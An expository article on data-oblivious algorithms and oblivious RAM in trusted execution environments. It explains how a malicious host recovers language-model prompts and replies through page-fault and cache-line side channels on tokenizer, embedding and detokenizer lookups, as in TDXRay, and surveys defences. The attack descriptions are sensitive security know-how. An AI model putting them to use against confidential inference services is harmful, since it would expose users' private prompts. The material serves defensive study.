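# Data-oblivious algorithms and oblivious RAM inside enclaves

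## Enclaves, memory addresses and the stages of a language model

Data-oblivious algorithms and oblivious RAM (ORAM) are methods for keeping secrets out of a program's pattern of memory accesses. A data-oblivious program accesses memory in a pattern that depends only on public quantities, such as the length of its input. ORAM stores data so that someone watching the storage can count the requests but cannot tell which items they were for. Both are used in cloud computing and, more recently, in serving language models, where a company's machines process prompts that may contain medical questions or private messages.

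Encryption has long protected such data on disk and in transit across a network, but it did not protect it during processing, because a processor computes on unencrypted values. In an ordinary cloud, a program called the hypervisor divides one physical machine among several virtual ones. As Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026) explain in *AMD SEV-SNP*, the hypervisor can read and write all the memory of every virtual machine and its registers, the small slots in the processor that hold the values in use at that instant. A cloud operator, a dishonest employee or an intruder with enough privilege can therefore copy whatever a customer's program handles.

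An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment (TEE), is a hardware-isolated program or virtual machine whose memory the machine's owner cannot read. The host is the untrusted operating system or hypervisor outside the enclave, together with whoever controls that software. Most of the difficulties in this subject arise because the host still decides when the enclave gets processor time and where its data sit in memory.

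### Process enclaves, confidential virtual machines and GPU enclaves

Enclaves differ mainly in how much they enclose. Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) isolates a single process (one running program) or only part of one. The operating system stays outside, so there is little code to trust. However, *Flexible remote attestation of pre-SNP SEV VMs using SGX enclaves* (2023) notes that developers typically have to redesign an application significantly before it will run in such a small enclave.

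A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Intel's version is TDX (Trust Domain Extensions) and AMD's is SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging). Existing server programs can run inside one with few changes, and *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that its memory can reach several terabytes. But because the operating system is inside the protected boundary, the hardware does not guard against flaws in it.

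The two makers enforce the boundary differently. Intel places its own signed software, the TDX Module, between the host and the virtual machine, and the host must request every change through the module. AMD leaves more of the management with the hypervisor and has the hardware check the results. A separate small processor on the chip generates the encryption keys, and a hardware-enforced table records which memory page belongs to which virtual machine, so the host cannot swap or replay pages undetected.

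Neither design covers a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that does the arithmetic for most large models. NVIDIA offers GPU enclaves on its H100 and later chips. These extend the protection to the GPU's memory, which holds the model's weights and intermediate results, and data is encrypted as it moves between the CPU and the GPU. A GPU enclave works with a confidential virtual machine, which holds the GPU's driver and the serving software. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, warn that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of the pipeline. This matters here because a prompt passes through the CPU before it reaches the GPU.

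Remote attestation lets a distant user verify that an enclave is really there and which code it loaded. The hardware measures the code at launch by computing a short fingerprint of it, then signs a report containing that fingerprint. The user's device checks the signature and the fingerprint before it sends anything. Attestation does not prove that the code is free of faults, as Asad and colleagues point out. A program that leaks its secrets through its memory accesses will still pass.

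Several large companies now rely on this technology to keep promises to their users. Meta processes WhatsApp messages, for example to summarize unread threads, in confidential virtual machines with GPUs in confidential mode, and its design is meant to protect against attackers including malicious or compromised insiders (Meta, 2025). In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute, its service for AI requests that go to a server, from its own data centres to Google Cloud. *Apple's Expanding Private Cloud Compute* lists the hardware as NVIDIA GPUs with confidential computing, Intel processors with TDX and Google's Titan security chip. *Google's Private AI Compute* describes Google's own service, which runs Gemini models on the company's TPU chips within "Titanium Intelligence Enclaves". A Private Computing team at OpenAI is building private inference on trusted execution environments, and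 the company said in November 2026 that it was testing the feature, as Miller (2026) reports in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*.

These operators promise, or are working towards, a system in which even they cannot read the data. That is harder to guarantee than protection from outsiders, because the operators run the host.

### Pages, caches and what encryption leaves visible

A program refers to memory by virtual addresses, which the processor translates into real locations using page tables. These tables map memory in blocks called pages, usually of 4 KB (4,096 bytes), rather than byte by byte. Translation does not change a byte's position within its page.

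In a virtual machine, addresses are translated twice. The guest, the system inside the virtual machine, keeps a first set of tables that map virtual addresses to what it treats as physical memory, and a second set maps those to the actual memory chips. The host needs some control over the second set because it allocates the machine's memory. Under SEV-SNP the hypervisor edits those tables directly, while under TDX it sends requests to the TDX Module.

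When a table has no valid entry for a page, or the entry forbids the access, the processor stops the program and passes control to the system software, along with the page's address. This is called a page fault, and it routinely lets an operating system supply memory only when a program first needs it. The host also learns from it which page the guest was trying to use. A host that deliberately makes pages unavailable can use successive faults to learn the order in which the guest visits its pages, without reading their contents. The TDX Module does not prevent this. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues obtained page-by-page traces of TDX guests through the ordinary management interface.

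The host can track the guest's memory accesses more finely through caches than through pages. A cache is a small, fast memory within the processor that keeps copies of recently used data in units called cache lines. Each line is 64 bytes, so a page contains 64 of them. Host and guest share the caches. The hardware stops the host from reading the guest's lines, but a memory operation takes a different time depending on whether a line is in the cache, so the host can infer from timings which lines the guest has just used.

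Memory encryption does not hide which addresses a program accesses. The encryption engines sit in the memory controller, at the edge of the processor chip, where they encrypt data leaving the chip and decrypt data entering it. Addresses must remain usable so that the memory can return the right item and the host can supply the right page. Scrambling the addresses once, in a fixed way, would achieve little, because each item would keep its new address, and an observer who had seen the program handle some known inputs could work out which address belonged to which item. For this reason, Lee and colleagues assume that the adversary knows the layout of the tables it is watching, even where the program randomizes that layout at startup.

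A toy example may help. Suppose that a clinic's program, running in an enclave, holds the private answer to a yes-or-no question about a patient. It stores the answer as *b*, with 0 for no and 1 for yes, and uses it to fetch advice from a table of two rows. If the table begins at address *A* and each row is *s* bytes long, the program reads from address *A* + *b* × *s*. The host cannot read *b*, and it cannot read the advice. If it can tell the two addresses apart, however, it has the answer. Whether it can do so depends on the size of the rows (the table here begins at the start of a page):

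| Row size | Where the two rows lie | Host that sees pages | Host that sees cache lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 bytes | In the same cache line | Cannot tell yes from no | Cannot tell yes from no |
| 64 bytes | In different lines of one page | Cannot tell yes from no | Learns the answer |
| 4,096 bytes | In different pages | Learns the answer | Learns the answer |

The 32-byte rows are safe only because of where the table happens to sit in memory. If it started 32 bytes later, the rows would fall into different cache lines. Larger tables reveal more with each access. If a table has 131,072 (2^17) rows, each in its own cache line, one observed lookup reveals 17 bits, enough to identify the row exactly. Instructions are also stored in memory, so a program that runs one routine for yes and another for no reveals the answer through the addresses of its code.

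### The adversary

A program's access trace is the sequence of memory addresses it accesses, seen at the granularity of pages or cache lines. The trace is a side channel, which is any effect of a computation, other than its output, from which an observer can infer secrets.

From here on, the adversary is a host that controls scheduling and memory management. It can pause, resume and interrupt the enclave, decide which physical pages back its memory, and observe which pages and cache lines it touches. It cannot read the enclave's memory or registers. It also carries the enclave's network traffic, so it can observe the timing and length of encrypted messages. Hornetz and colleagues assume nearly the same host, with full control of the hypervisor but no cooperation from the guest. A real host's measurements are noisier and may miss accesses, but a defence that relied on this noise would fail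 as soon as someone found a cleaner way to measure.

This model excludes two kinds of attack. The host can always switch the machine off, which no enclave design tries to prevent, and attackers can physically tamper with the hardware. Asad and colleagues describe how excluding physical attacks leaves a cloud customer in the slightly odd position of distrusting a company as operator of the hypervisor while trusting the same company not to tamper with the hardware.

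The chipmakers do not promise to stop this adversary. The TDX threat model explicitly excludes side channels that arise from shared parts of the processor, such as caches, and leaves software developers to contain them. SEV-SNP has a similar exclusion, although AMD has added mitigations for several specific attacks. Making the access trace harmless is therefore up to the program inside the enclave.

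### From prompt to reply

A language model's access trace reveals much more at some stages of its work than at others. Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that process text as a sequence of tokens. Each token is a word or a fragment of a word and has its own number.

The tokenizer turns text into these numbers and typically runs on the CPU. Many current models use byte-pair encoding, which splits each word into characters, then repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces according to a ranked table of permitted merges. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the program processes the string "_BPE" by joining "_" with "B" and "P" with "E", then finds no rule for joining the results and stops with two tokens. At each step the program reads either the merge table or the vocabulary table, which assigns the numbers, and the text determines where in the table it looks,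 as in the clinic example. Hornetz and colleagues have reconstructed users' prompts from such lookups.

The next stage is the embedding lookup. The embedding table has one row for each token number, and each row is a vector, a long list of numbers that represents the token within the model. Fetching a row is again a read at a private index. A vector of 4,096 two-byte numbers takes up 8,192 bytes, the size of two pages, so a host could tell most rows apart by seeing which pages are read, even if it couldn't see cache lines. The table is usually in GPU memory, out of the host's view, but an operator exposes the lookups by running the whole model on a CPU or by keeping the table in CPU memory to save GPU memory.

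The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen, on the GPU. Each layer has an attention step, which combines information from different positions in the text, and a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both steps consist almost entirely of multiplications by large matrices of weights. A standard model reads all of these weights regardless of the text, and its memory accesses depend on the number of tokens, not on which tokens they are. Mixture-of-experts models are an exception because they send each token through only a few of many alternative feed-forward blocks, chosen based on the token.

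After the last layer, the model has a score for every token in its vocabulary. The program chooses the next token by either taking the one with the highest score or drawing at random with probabilities determined by the scores. This usually also happens on the GPU, though some serving programs do it on the CPU. The detokenizer then turns the chosen token's number back into text through another table lookup on the CPU, which can expose the reply.

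Lee and colleagues, following existing deployments, treat the GPU's memory and main cache as trusted because both lie within the GPU's own package. The division between the two chips matters because, under that assumption, the exposed stages are the first and last, where text enters and leaves. The case for protecting those stages first therefore depends on an assumption about what a host can observe.

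Generation has two phases, with different costs. In prefill the model processes all the tokens of the prompt, many at a time, and stores intermediate results for later use. In decode it produces the reply one token at a time, and each new token becomes input for the next. Engineers accordingly measure two delays. Time to first token is the delay before a response begins, and it includes tokenization and prefill. Time between tokens is the delay between successive tokens of the reply. For a reply of *n* tokens,

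total time ≈ time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time between tokens.

A reply of 300 tokens takes about 6.5 seconds if the first token takes half a second and the rest arrive 20 milliseconds apart. A countermeasure that adds 10 milliseconds to the tokenizer's work on the prompt delays the reply by only that much, which nobody would notice. If it adds 10 milliseconds to the detokenizer's work on each token, and the server cannot overlap that work with the GPU's, the reply takes about 9.5 seconds.

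## How memory accesses reveal a prompt

The claim that a host can recover prompts from an enclave's memory accesses rests on four premises:

1. The host can observe which addresses the enclave accesses.
2. Some of those addresses depend on the text of the prompt.
3. The host can learn which address goes with which piece of text.
4. The pieces, put in order, give back the prompt.

The argument fails if any one of these fails on real machines. Data-oblivious programs, for instance, aim to make the second one false.

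### What a host can observe

The oldest evidence dates from 2015, when Xu, Cui and Peinado showed that an untrusted operating system could extract secrets from an SGX enclave by deliberately causing page faults, which they called a controlled-channel attack. The resulting record of page accesses is exact, unlike one inferred from timing measurements. Other researchers later used the hypervisor to obtain similar records from virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV, the predecessor of SEV-SNP. SEV-SNP still allows this monitoring, which AMD's guarantees explicitly exclude, as Hornetz and colleagues point out.

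Cache attacks gave observers finer detail but more noise. A common one, Prime+Probe, detects when another program displaces the observer's data from a cache set, a small group of slots that many addresses share. The observer learns that the program used one of those addresses but not which one, and unrelated activity produces the same signal. Researchers have demonstrated Prime+Probe against SEV and TDX.

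Intel designed TDX with some of this history in mind. It removed the host's direct access to the second set of page tables and added a defence against single-stepping, in which the host interrupts the guest after every instruction. Rauscher, Wilke and colleagues (2025) bypassed that defence in *TDXploit*. Google security reviewers warned in 2023 that the host might be able to use its ordinary page-management requests in place of the old page-fault attack, but they had no TDX hardware to test this. Hornetz and colleagues confirmed the warning on three generations of Intel's Xeon server processors.

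They also found three signals at the level of cache lines. The first is a delay when the host tries to read the guest's private memory. The read fails, but it takes measurably longer if the guest has the line in its cache, and longer still if the guest has written to it. The delay is specific to one 64-byte line, so activity elsewhere in the same cache set does not affect it. The second signal comes from a processor feature that groups memory operations into all-or-nothing transactions. The transaction fails if the guest holds the line, and the host can detect this without a clock. The third comes from a power-saving instruction that wakes a processor core when something accesses a chosen line.

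Hornetz and colleagues tested the reliability of these signals on an old version of the AES cipher in the OpenSSL library. Its lookup tables leak, and OpenSSL disables it by default, but researchers have long used it to compare cache attacks. They tried to recover part of the first byte of the key. The transaction signal succeeded in all 1,000 trials after 100 encryptions for each value of a known input byte, which took 89 milliseconds. The clock-based signal needed 2,000 encryptions per value and succeeded in 99.4% of trials. These results suggest that noise, the usual objection to cache attacks, is a weak objection when the host has these signals.

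### Pages for the order, cache lines for the detail

Neither the page-level nor the cache-level signal is strong enough alone to recover a prompt well. For example, llama.cpp, a widely used open-source program for running language models, stores the 128,256 tokens of Meta's Llama 3.2 vocabulary across 2,175 pages, or about 59 tokens per page. A host that saw only pages would know the exact order of the lookups but would have about 59 candidate tokens for each.

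A host that observes cache lines can tell most of those candidates apart, because each entry takes up roughly one line. But the cache doesn't record the order in which lines were used. By checking a line, the host can learn only whether the guest has used it since the last check, not when, and it learns nothing if other data has evicted the line in the meantime. The vocabulary's pages also contain about 139,000 lines, far too many to check between lookups.

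A page fault solves both problems because it pauses the guest. The host knows which page the guest was just using, and it can check only that page's 64 cache lines before the guest resumes. The host learns the sequence from the faults and identifies the entry at each step from the cache lines. Hornetz and colleagues call this combination TDXRay.

### How a tokenizer's lookups depend on the text

Llama.cpp stores its vocabulary in a hash table. To find a token's number, the program runs the token's text through a hash function, a fixed calculation that turns any string into a bucket number. Each bucket holds a short list of entries, and the program checks them in order until it finds the token.

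In an example from the TDXRay paper, the string "Hello" leads to bucket 2,813, where the program reads "PAINT", then finds "Hello" and stops. The string "_World" leads to bucket 3,642, where the program reads "_Gener" and "thereum" before it finds "_World". All five entries are on different pages. A host that knows which page holds each entry sees an access to the page for "PAINT", then the page for "Hello", then an unrelated page that the program uses after every lookup. It can conclude that the text contained "Hello".

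Sometimes the last line the program read could belong to either of two tokens. The earlier accesses show which bucket the program was searching, and usually only one of the two tokens belongs there. When the program read only one entry, this check is unavailable, so Hornetz and colleagues used a rule of thumb that is right in most cases.

The tokenizer looks up far more strings than the prompt's final tokens, because byte-pair encoding tries many joins before it reaches them. For the test prompt "Please reverse 'dlroW olleH'", llama.cpp also looked up "lease", "verse" and dozens of other fragments. A search for a string that is not in the vocabulary runs to the end of the bucket, and the host may mistake the last entry for a match. The host can still read the prompt despite these extra lookups, because once the tokenizer has chosen the final tokens for a line of text, it looks up their numbers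 in order, in one unbroken run.

Because the tokenizer normally runs on the CPU, a GPU enclave does nothing to hide these lookups.

### Learning where each token lies

The host still needs a map from addresses to tokens. Vocabularies are mostly public, even for confidential models, because companies typically build these models by further training a public one and keep its tokenizer. The hash function is also public, and llama.cpp lays out a given vocabulary's entries the same way every time. The guest's operating system scatters the pages across physical memory but does not change an entry's position within its page. So once the host has located one token, it has also located the 58 or so others on the same page.

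That reduces the task from finding 128,256 entries to finding 2,175 pages. The host can do this by submitting prompts whose text it knows and observing which pages the guest uses. A service open to the public will accept such prompts. In the test with Llama 3.2, mapping each page took about 10 seconds and the whole map took about six hours, with near-perfect accuracy. Hornetz and colleagues call this version unoptimized and outline others that would need far fewer prompts.

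The map works for every user's prompts until the process restarts. Restarting the server every few hours would defeat the attack at the speed the researchers measured, but might not stop a faster version. A secret vocabulary that the operator built from scratch would also defeat the attack as tested, though they consider such cases rare. They suggest a secret, randomized hash function as a partial defence, but warn that other attacks may not need the complete map.

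### How much of the text comes back

Hornetz and colleagues ran the full test on two small models of about a billion parameters each, Llama 3.2 and Google's Gemma 3. They drew 500 single-sentence questions at random from the Stanford Question Answering Dataset and let the guest process each one only once. A language model, GPT-5 nano, then picked the prompt out of the surrounding fragments. They scored each result by

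similarity = 1 − *d*(*P*, *P*′) / max(|*P*|, |*P*′|),

where *P* is the real prompt, *P*′ the recovered one, |*P*| and |*P*′| their lengths in characters, and *d* the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other.

| | Llama 3.2 | Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Perfect recoveries, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| Recoveries below 50% similarity | 26 | 14 |
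| Average time to tokenize under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The averages combine exact recoveries with partial ones. More than half the questions were recovered with no wrong characters. The remaining 213 for Llama 3.2 must have averaged about 80%, which usually means a damaged word or short passage in an otherwise legible question. The delays are short enough that a user would hardly notice them.

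GPT-5 nano may have guessed some of the missing words, since a language model can do this with ordinary English questions. A second experiment avoided this by searching the raw trace without a language model. The researchers generated 500 fictitious customer profiles, with random names, addresses, card numbers and US Social Security numbers, and counted an item only if it appeared in the trace character for character. The Social Security number appeared in 90.8% of cases for Llama 3.2 and 99.8% for Gemma 3. The complete card details (number, expiry date and security code) appeared in 79.2% and 93.6%. Home addresses matched less often because they are longer, and some of the mismatches were trivial, such as a slash in place of the full stop in "Ave."

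These experiments favoured the host. The guest had a single processor core and ran a program written for the test, and the accuracy figures assume that the six-hour setup had already succeeded. The researchers tested only llama.cpp, whose hash table has its own layout. A commercial server may tokenize many users' prompts at once on many cores, which would interleave their lookups, and the experiments do not show how well the host could separate them. However, a malicious host decides how many cores a guest gets and when each one runs, so it could try to recreate some of the favourable conditions. The results show that an ordinary tokenizer inside a TDX guest can leak a whole prompt in one pass, but the experiments did not measure how often an attack would succeed against a particular commercial service.

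### Attacks on embeddings and detokenizers

Four other groups recovered text in 2025 and 2026 from the table lookups of language models running outside enclaves. They observed the lookups from an ordinary process on the same machine as the model, with no control over page tables or scheduling. Their work is relevant to enclaves because it shows which other lookups depend on the text.

Three of the groups studied the embedding table. Adiletta and Sunar (2025), in *Spill The Beans*, monitored its rows while a model wrote a reply. Their process could watch only about 200 tokens effectively, because with a longer list a row would drop out of the cache before the process checked it again. In a single pass they recovered up to 40% of the tokens of plain English text and 80% to 90% of a random API key, a kind of password that programs use to identify themselves to a service. A host that can pause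 its victim would not be under the same time pressure to check each row before it leaves the cache.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Said*, recovered both replies and prompts, with average character-level similarity of 94.8% and 82.7% respectively. Prompts are harder because the model looks up many of their tokens in parallel, which scrambles the order. With prompts of around 200 tokens, similarity fell to about a third. (TDXRay avoids this problem because a tokenizer's final lookups come in order.) Gao and colleagues also reported that the recovered prompts were 98.0% similar in meaning, but that measure overstates the attack's success. Their reconstruction model still scored 91.5% on meaning when given only the recovered reply and no trace of the prompt, against 96.9% with the trace. The gap was much wider on characters, 55.2% against 76.2%.

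Running a model on a GPU does not always hide the embedding lookup. Adiletta and Sunar ran their model on a GPU and still saw the accesses from the CPU. They suspected a feature that keeps copies of the same data in both chips' memory. Gao and colleagues report that popular programs for running models locally, including llama.cpp, leave the lookup on the CPU by default even when a GPU does the rest, which may be a simpler explanation. Their attack worked on nine of ten such programs in GPU mode. It failed on Hugging Face's Transformers library, which does the lookup on the GPU.

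A GPU that shares a cache with the CPU offers less protection. Xu, Roy and colleagues (2026) showed this in *SLAC* on Apple's M1, a personal-computer chip that combines the two. From the CPU, they observed the GPU's embedding lookups and identified which of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock symbols a prompt mentioned, with 76% to 95% accuracy depending on the model and method. The usual assumption about GPU memory therefore holds only for particular hardware, though the result does not carry over directly to NVIDIA's server GPUs, which have their own main cache.

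The detokenizer exposes the reply wherever the embedding table sits. The attack in *Detokenization Leaks* (Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues, 2026) used by far the least detailed observations of the attacks described here. It could distinguish only 64 cache sets, each shared by thousands of tokens. A classifier given a single observation named the right token less than 1% of the time. A language model trained on sequences of observations did far better because it could use the regularities of English. Depending on the computer, the software and the model under attack, it reconstructed between 57% and 87% of full replies to general questions well enough for another language model to judge them equivalent in meaning.

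That judge sometimes accepted sentences with different meanings as equivalent, such as one about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome. The success rate for the opening of a reply was also lower on a live system, the AI agent OpenClaw, at 30% compared with 62% in the comparable controlled test. Weiss and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that detokenizers leak, and weaker evidence of how much an unprivileged process can recover in practice.

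The host of an enclave would see far more than 64 cache sets. Hornetz and colleagues did not attack a detokenizer, but they worked out what its lookups would reveal. In llama.cpp the table is an array with 40 bytes per token. Eight entries therefore span exactly five cache lines. If the first entry starts at the beginning of a line, and the program reads each entry from end to end, each of the eight touches a different line or pair of neighbouring lines:

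| Entry | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines touched | 1 | 1, 2 | 2 | 2, 3 | 3, 4 | 4 | 4, 5 | 5 |

The pattern then repeats, so under ideal conditions the lines identify the token exactly, even though an entry is smaller than a line.

The methods of observation differ more than the leaks do:

| Work | Lookup observed | What the observer relied on | Shown in an enclave? |
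|---|---|---|---|
| Hornetz and colleagues | Tokenizer | Control of the host | Yes, Intel TDX |
| Adiletta and Sunar | Embedding table | Memory shared with the model | No |
| Gao and colleagues | Embedding table | Memory shared with the model | No |
| Xu and colleagues | Embedding table on the GPU | A cache shared by CPU and GPU | No |
| Weiss and colleagues | Detokenizer | A shared processor core and shared program code | No |

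An enclave would block some of these routes. For example, other processes can't share its private memory, so the technique used by Adiletta and Sunar, and by Gao and colleagues, would not work unchanged. But the addresses accessed by the program inside the enclave would still depend on the text, and the TDX host has other ways to observe them. Embedding lookups on the CPU and detokenizers would therefore probably leak inside a confidential virtual machine too, though none of these five papers demonstrates this.

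### Who should fix it

Intel responded to TDXRay in a security announcement on 2 April 2026. It said the attack relies on memory accesses that depend on secrets, and on observations that the architecture permits. Intel said software inside the enclave can mitigate such attacks when developers follow its best practices for side-channel resistance. AMD responded similarly on 12 May. It classed the techniques as known behaviour outside the SEV-SNP threat model and advised developers to use constant-time algorithms and avoid data accesses that depend on secrets. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) note on their project website that their four signals exploit features specific to Intel's chips, although others have shown cache attacks on AMD's.

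Intel is right that software can close this particular leak. Hornetz and colleagues replaced the tokenizer's hash table with an oblivious one and considered the overhead acceptable. But they object that application developers lack practical, general-purpose tools to assess what their programs leak, let alone prevent it. Tokenizer developers, for example, wrote an ordinary hash table for speed and had no reason to think of it as security code. A company that runs the tokenizer in an enclave may not know that the table needs changing. TDXRay is partly an attempt to supply a tool for assessing leaks, and the researchers published its code so that others can examine their own platforms.

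They also want hardware changes for two purposes. The first is to stop the host from tracking pages. Intel could let a guest disable the requests that the host uses to make the guest's pages unavailable. The host needs those requests for tasks such as moving a running guest to another machine, but many guests never move. A narrower version would reserve a set of pages whose mapping and permissions cannot change while the guest runs. A tokenizer's tables could be stored in those pages, and the host would get no faults from them.

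The second purpose is to isolate cache lines. At present the processor does not let the host's and the guest's versions of the same physical line occupy the cache together, and the host detects the resulting conflict. The two versions could coexist if the cache also recorded whose encryption key each line belongs to. Alternatively, the processor could make every host access to private memory behave like a cache miss, or refuse the access. Either change would remove the clock-based and transaction signals but would not stop Prime+Probe, which only needs the host and guest to compete for space in the same cache.

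As the reviewers of the TDXRay paper remarked, these proposals are untested because testing them would require modifying Intel's silicon. At best, they could help future processors. For machines already in data centres, the remaining options are to change the software or have the guest watch for the unusual numbers of page faults and cache misses that tracing causes. Turning off the cache would make the machine prohibitively slow and would not prevent tracing through page faults.

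Companies that run private inference services have known of the problem since November 2025, when Hornetz and colleagues notified Apple, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. Several of the paper's authors work at Google. According to a secondhand summary, sysdesign-wiki's *TDXray (side-channel research)*, Google cited the work in a post of 27 May 2026 and acknowledged that researchers "regularly discover side-channel vulnerabilities" in enclaves. The post is about a system for aggregating data, so it does not show whether Google or any other operator has changed the tokenizer in its own AI service.

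## Data-oblivious and constant-time programs

Intel and AMD both responded to TDXRay by advising developers to avoid memory accesses that depend on secrets. Following that advice means deciding which facts about the data are secret and rewriting every lookup and branch that involves them. The resulting processor instructions must also behave as the source code suggests, and they may not.

### A definition

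Let *T*(*x*) be a program's access trace on the input *x*, and let *p*(*x*) be the facts about *x* that the designer declares public, such as its length. If the program makes random choices, its trace varies from run to run. The program is data-oblivious if, for any two inputs *x* and *y* with *p*(*x*) = *p*(*y*), and any set *S* of traces,

Pr[*T*(*x*) ∈ *S*] = Pr[*T*(*y*) ∈ *S*].

*An Algorithmic Framework For Differentially Private Data Analysis on Trusted Processors* (Allen, Nori and colleagues, 2018) defines the property this way, and in its examples the public fact is the size of the data. Each possible trace is as likely with one input as with the other, so an observer can't tell the two inputs apart even with unlimited computing power. Many designs use a slightly weaker definition, in which the probabilities may differ by a negligible amount or in a way that no feasible computation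 could detect. *TENNOR* (Qu, Ateniese and colleagues, 2026), a system for training neural networks inside an enclave, uses the second of these, the computational version.

Cryptographers often state the definition with a simulator, an imaginary program that receives only the public facts and produces a fake trace. If fake traces have the same distribution as real ones, a real trace reveals nothing beyond the public facts.

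The two definitions are equivalent, at least for programs whose output is deterministic. If a simulator exists, the traces of *x* and *y* both have the distribution it produces from *p*(*x*), so they have the same distribution. Conversely, if all inputs with the same public facts give the same distribution of traces, a simulator can construct any input with the given public facts, such as a string of zeros of the right length, run the program on it and output the trace.

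Programs with random outputs need a stricter test. A program that shuffles a list by moving each item straight to a randomly chosen place has the same distribution of traces for every list of a given length, but an observer of the moves learns the new order. *Data Oblivious Algorithms for Multicores* (Ramachandran and Shi, 2020) therefore compares the trace and the output jointly. The naive shuffle fails this test because the simulator is not given the output order and cannot produce a trace to match it. The paper's definition also lets the observer see exact addresses, even for data already in the cache, so it covers many cache attacks.

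### What the designer declares public

The definition lets a designer declare any or all of the input public. Every program is data-oblivious if the whole input is public. If even the length is secret, a program must do as much work for a one-word prompt as for the longest prompt it accepts. A natural compromise for a language model is to make the number of tokens public, so the program may take longer over longer prompts but must treat any two 50-token prompts alike.

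TENNOR, for example, protects the values of a network's input features but treats the number and positions of the non-zero features as public. If each feature stood for a word, with zero for words that do not occur, those positions would reveal which words a document contained. Qu and colleagues state this limit and calculate that removing it, by processing every feature in a fixed order whether or not it is zero, would add at most 0.07% to the time for a training batch. Their reported speeds do not include this step. Anyone assessing a claim of obliviousness should therefore check what it treats as public before checking the proof.

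### Encryption, constant-time code and differential privacy

Encryption hides only the contents of memory and obliviousness hides only the addresses, so the two must be used together. Allen and colleagues, for example, assume that encrypting the same record twice gives different results, so that an observer cannot tell whether a program has written back an old value or a new one.

Constant-time programming comes from cryptography, where programmers use it to protect keys. According to *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025), the code must not use secrets to decide a branch (a point where the program goes one of two ways) or to compute a memory address. Many programmers also rule out using secrets in instructions whose duration depends on the values they handle, such as division on some processors. Despite its name, a constant-time program can still take longer on a longer input.

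Code that follows the constant-time rules on branches and addresses is data-oblivious, because public values alone determine which instructions it runs and where it reads. The rule on instructions goes beyond data-obliviousness, since a division whose running time depends on secret values leaves the addresses unchanged. A data-oblivious program need not be constant-time. For example, ORAM, which moves data to random places to hide requests, is data-oblivious even though it computes its addresses from secret random numbers, which the address rule, read literally, forbids.

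A weaker goal is oblivious differential privacy, which Allen and colleagues introduced for statistics about many people. It lets the trace reveal a little, as long as no single person's record affects it much. Take two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ of the same size that differ in one record. For any set *O* of outputs and any set *S* of traces, the program must satisfy

Pr[output ∈ *O* and trace ∈ *S*, given *D*₁] ≤ e^ε × Pr[output ∈ *O* and trace ∈ *S*, given *D*₂] + δ,

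where ε and δ are small numbers that set the permitted leak. Full obliviousness of the trace corresponds to ε = δ = 0 for every pair of databases of the same size, not only for pairs that differ in one record.

This relaxation can save work. To count the records of each type in a database, Allen and colleagues add a random number of fake records of each type, then enough dummies to make the total a fixed number. They shuffle everything obliviously, then count without hiding which counter the program updates. The host learns only noisy totals from these updates, and the program was going to publish those totals anyway.

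The relaxation works much less well for a private prompt, because all the tokens belong to one person. If each token counts as a record and δ is zero, the guarantee for two prompts that differ in 100 tokens weakens to a factor of e^(100ε). Even with ε = 0.1, a given trace could be about 22,000 times as likely under one prompt as under the other.

### Four hard cases

Binary search finds an entry in a sorted table by checking the middle, then the middle of the half that remains, and so on. With 1,023 entries, a program can always make exactly ten checks, so the number of accesses reveals nothing about the entry. But the position of each check shows which half the program chose, and the ten choices together identify the entry, so binary search is not data-oblivious unless the result is public.

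Suppose a program looks up words in a hash table whose buckets all have the same length, using a secret hash function picked at random. A single lookup passes the test because it goes to a random bucket whatever the word is. Two lookups fail because the program visits the same bucket twice if the word repeats, but usually visits two buckets if the words differ. In a long prompt, the host would see which words recur and how often, and could guess the common ones. This is a further reason to treat the randomized hash function that Hornetz and colleagues suggested as only a partial defence.

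**Early exit from a loop.** *FreeSBee* (Ganz, Knothe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that compares a typed password with the real one, character by character, and stops at the first mismatch. The number of steps reveals how many leading characters were right. Someone who could submit guesses and count the steps would need at most 208 guesses (26 × 8) to find a password of eight lower-case letters, instead of about 209 billion. The oblivious version sets a flag to false at the first mismatch, continues to the last character, and then returns the flag. The number of steps then depends only on the length, which has to be public. FreeSBee, a system that makes this change automatically, rejects loops that have no public stopping point, because they would never end without their secret exits.

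The clinic's program with 64-byte rows accesses different cache lines within one page, so it is oblivious to a host that sees only pages, but not to one that also sees lines, as in the TDXRay experiments. *Fast Fully Oblivious Compaction and Shuffling* (Sasy, Johnson and Goldberg, 2022) distinguishes degrees of obliviousness, from pages down to lines and then to the 8-byte words within a line. It treats the program's path through its own code separately. Its algorithms are designed to be oblivious in all these respects, including at the word level in case attacks become that precise.

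### Choosing without revealing the choice

The clinic's program described earlier used a private answer *b*, either 0 or 1, to choose which of two rows of advice to read. An oblivious version reads both rows and then keeps one.

It can do this with a mask. Processors store −1 as a string of ones, so computing −*b* gives all zeros when *b* is 0 and all ones when *b* is 1. The program then computes

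result = (row₁ AND mask) OR (row₀ AND NOT mask),

where AND, OR and NOT act on each bit separately. Suppose row₀ is 0110 and row₁ is 1010. If *b* is 1, the mask is 1111, so the left side gives 1010, the right side gives 0000, and the result is 1010. If *b* is 0, the two sides give 0000 and 0110, and the result is 0110. The program executes the same instructions and reads the same addresses in both cases.

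Many processors can also do this in one step with a conditional move, an instruction that copies a value only if a condition holds. Alam and Chen (2023) point out in *Making Your Program Oblivious* that the instruction reads the value whether or not it copies it, so the read reveals nothing about the condition.

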